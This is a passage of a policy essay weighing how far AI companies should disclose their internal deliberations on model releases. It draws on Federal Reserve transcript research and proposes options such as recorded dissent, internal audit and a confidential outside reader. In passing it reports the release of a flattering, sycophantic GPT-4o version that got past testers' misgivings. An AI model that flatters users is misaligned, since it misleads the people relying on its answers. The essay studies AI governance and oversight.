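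Letting outsiders see how decisions turned out doesn't always solve the problem either, and Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that it can do harm when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that a model would help someone build a biological weapon. An adviser who says "safe" will probably look right, but a 30% chance of that outcome is an excellent reason to delay. Companies could reduce the problem by asking for probabilities instead of verdicts, since an adviser who wrote "30%" would not look foolish if nothing happened.

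### How a company differs from the committee

The Fed's five-year delay fits Prat's theory fairly well. By the time a transcript comes out, readers know what happened to inflation and employment, so they can judge the advice along with its results. They often won't know the results of an AI company's decision, especially a decision to withhold a model.

The committee also answers a similar question eight times a year, in scheduled meetings that every member attends. An AI company's decision about a release may develop over weeks of messages, tests and private conversations among people who never all meet. The Fed had tapes because its staff wanted accurate minutes. A company would first have to decide which conversations counted as deliberation, and people could easily move the real argument to those it left out.

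Central bankers also have more protection than company employees. Greenspan could not dismiss a regional bank president for disagreeing with him, and governors have terms of up to 14 years. But the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have a weak effect. A chief executive who hires and pays the other people in the room is likely to dominate at least as much. A transcript of their meetings might then mostly record people trying to persuade the chief executive, or choosing not to try.

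AI companies also differ in whose opinions affect careers. In Prat's model, publication creates the audience that the adviser wants to impress. A safety researcher at OpenAI already has such an audience, because managers can hear the researcher's advice and decide on promotion or dismissal. Publication would add outsiders, some of whom might respect an unpopular warning and offer its author a job. Studies of the Fed can't show which audience would matter more to an AI researcher.

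### Checking promises, learning from errors and the public's stake

Supporters of more openness want to know whether companies keep their word. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* criticized Google in 2025 for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, despite a commitment to publish reports on major new models. It quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

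But outsiders noticed the missing report without seeing any of Google's deliberations. If a company promises to publish a document or pause at a threshold, its actions are usually enough to show whether it kept the promise. Deliberations matter more when the promise is vague, like the promises to "consider" pausing that Stelling and colleagues found, because only a record of the discussion could show whether anyone considered pausing, and for how long.

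Openness could also help people learn from mistakes. Transformer suggests that outside experts might have spotted the gap in OpenAI's testing that let through the flattering version of GPT-4o. To do that, they would have needed a list of the tests, not a transcript. A transcript would have been more useful for learning how a company comes to trust its users' ratings over its own testers' unease, a kind of choice that other companies also make.

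Published records of deliberations would include risky decisions that happened to turn out well. A company can reply that it already studies its errors and can publish an account afterwards, as OpenAI did in May 2025, but nobody demands an account of a risky decision that turned out well. If a company released five models over its testers' objections and only the fifth caused harm, records of the first four discussions would be valuable evidence that it had been lucky.

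The broadest argument is that people who bear a risk should have some say in it. A policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed about a California AI safety bill agreed on this in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). They wrote that companies want democratic decisions about AI, but that these are impossible if the public doesn't know what the companies are building.

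Their remedies were more modest than publishing deliberations. A company would announce when it first saw a major new ability in a model, perhaps anonymously through a government body. It would also publish the goals it trained the model to follow and a redacted safety case. The law would protect employees who reported serious risks. The public would learn about the danger and the company's reasons for accepting it, but not who had disagreed.

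Pitseys goes further in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, arguing that democratic principles justify publicity even if it makes deliberation worse. The paper bases this argument on negotiations over a reform of the Belgian state in 2010 and 2011. Citizens have a stronger claim to hear the people who govern them than a company's managers, since they can usually refuse to buy what a company sells. That distinction is weaker for AI companies, because refusing to buy a company's product doesn't protect anyone from a disaster it causes. Still, this seems a better argument for disclosing dangers and the reasons for decisions than for publishing every exchange that led to them.

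### Candour, secrets, lawsuits and staged records

Greenspan's worry about candour is the best-supported objection. If AI staff reacted as the Fed's newcomers did, they would arrive better prepared and ask fewer questions. Asking fewer questions could be dangerous in a safety meeting, where a naive question may expose a gap that everyone else has missed. A junior researcher, for example, might not want to ask in public what a test measures.

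Secrecy has not made AI companies safe for dissent, though. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman, and Korbak and colleagues said their dismissal had frightened people still at OpenAI. These people feared their own executives, who already knew or could find out what they thought. A rule against retaliation would help them more than secrecy does. Publication could help or hurt them, depending on whether executives would hesitate to dismiss someone whose warning was about to become public.

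Trade secrets are an obstacle, and Anthropic cited them when it redacted most of METR's best evidence. Some secrets lose their value with time. Prat mentions a proposal for American mutual funds to disclose their investments after a delay, usually 60 days, which regulators thought was long enough to stop rivals from copying them. A training method may stay useful for years, but a company could still publish the parts of a discussion that reveal no methods, such as a request for another week of testing.

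Security concerns are harder to address by delaying publication. A discussion of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could be as dangerous in five years as it is today, and a weakness in a monitoring system might still exist. A reader who commented on Transformer's article worried about leaks to hostile states and asked for practical mechanisms instead of more calls for transparency. The Fed makes small cuts to its transcripts, for example to protect the identity of some participants in its market operations. An AI company would need to make bigger cuts and would be tempted to remove embarrassing passages along with dangerous ones, so someone outside the company should check them.

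A family whose child has died can also sue OpenAI, whereas a borrower normally can't claim damages from the Fed for raising rates too late. A lawyer would therefore advise any AI company against publishing a discussion in which somebody predicted the harm. Legal discovery can already uncover such records, so publication would mainly let more people find them, sooner and at less expense.

Lawmakers could reduce the risk by barring lawyers from using the published version in a claim for damages, as they do with the National Transportation Safety Board's reports. Lawyers could still seek the original records through discovery, so victims would be little worse off than they are now. But companies might fear that lawyers would learn from the published version what to ask for.

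The most troublesome objection for an AI company is that people could settle matters privately and then read out speeches for the transcript. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, wrote that Greenspan used to visit the other governors in their offices before each meeting to explain his views. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such visits explain their results, because the committee closely follows the rules of a federal open-meetings law, which discourages the full committee from meeting informally, and because their main findings became stronger when they left out the governors.

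A company has no comparable rule. Four executives could agree on a release over dinner, then hold a meeting the next morning whose transcript showed nothing wrong. The transcript would still have some value, since an executive who gave a false reason on the record could later have to explain it to a court or a regulator. But readers who had only the transcript might trust the company more than they should.

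### Choosing how much to show

An AI company has several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table describes each one as if OpenAI had adopted it before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

| Arrangement | What the public might have learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | OpenAI valued good test results and users' ratings above its testers' misgivings | At launch |
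| Recorded dissent | How many testers or staff objected, and on what grounds | At launch |
| Delayed release | What people said in the meetings about the launch | 2030, with the Fed's delay |
| Internal audit | Probably nothing, though the board might have learned that no test covered sycophancy | Before or after launch |
| Confidential reader | Whether OpenAI's public reasons matched its records | Weeks or months after launch |

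Published reasons are the easiest to introduce, and the EU's Code already asks companies to give a regulator something similar. They let outsiders test an argument while there is still time to object. But a company writes them after it has decided, and can leave out whatever doesn't support the decision.

Recorded dissent would correct part of this. Judging by Meade's figures, many people who disagree will still vote with the majority, so a company should ask for reservations as well as votes. The published note could be as short as "Two of the nine people consulted wanted a delay, one because the tests didn't cover long conversations." Leaving out names would protect the dissenters from outsiders, but hardly from their managers, who would recognise them. It would also remove most of the credit they might get if they turned out to be right.

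With delayed release, the main choice is how long to wait. Prat's theory suggests waiting until people can judge the consequences. He notes that even Sweden, which has the oldest freedom-of-information law, doesn't give citizens a right to information about a public decision until the government carries it out. But if companies wait too long, the executives might have left, and the lessons might apply to models that nobody uses. A 2024 estimate put major AI model releases about 110 days apart, so a five-year delay would span roughly 16 of them. A year after a model's release would be a more useful starting point, with longer delays for passages that would still help an attacker or a rival.

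The Bank of England's rate-setters spend one day in free discussion and the next reading prepared statements of their views. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues like this compromise because publicity encourages people to prepare their statements but can make open debate sterile. An AI company could let its staff argue without a transcript, then ask each adviser for a signed one-page statement of their view before the decision. These statements would be easier to redact than a recording, and harder to rewrite after an accident if an outsider held copies.

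Internal audit keeps the whole record inside the company. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check how an organisation manages its risks and report directly to its board. They are standard in banks and listed companies, but most of the AI companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says such a team could examine the models, the systems around them and the company's governance. A governance audit covers who has the right to decide, how staff escalate a concern and who can override a safeguard.

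They judge that governance audits cost the least and stay accurate the longest, because a company's lines of authority change more slowly than its models. An in-house team protects secrets better, but an outside firm is more independent, so a company could combine its own head of audit with outside specialists who see only what they need. Auditors would also need to interview staff and read incident records, because a policy document can't show whether anyone follows it.

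Internal auditors could have asked who at OpenAI was allowed to overrule the testers, even if no outsider had thought to ask. An audit would be much less useful if the board itself wanted to rush. Gomez and colleagues mention that it is difficult to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders. The public would also normally see none of the findings. The EU's Code requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking that their risk management works and to report the results to the board, so they already have a reason to build an internal audit team.

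A confidential reader would be an outsider who could see the full record of a decision, question the people involved and publish a short statement on whether the company's stated reasons were its real ones and whether it had left out a serious objection. METR did something close to this when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. A reader who did this routinely could keep technical details and names private, so employees would have less reason to perform for an audience.

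The reader should choose which decisions to examine, and do so after the company has made them. Suppose a company makes 50 important decisions about its models in a year and hides a serious objection in five of them. A reader who picked ten at random would have about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five. The company would not know in advance which records to tidy up, and staging the deliberations for all 50 would take a lot of effort and require many people to keep quiet.

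As with METR, much would depend on how independent the reader was. A law could give the reader a fixed term, a budget the company doesn't control, and the right to publish one sentence, which nobody may edit, on whether the public account of a decision was fair.
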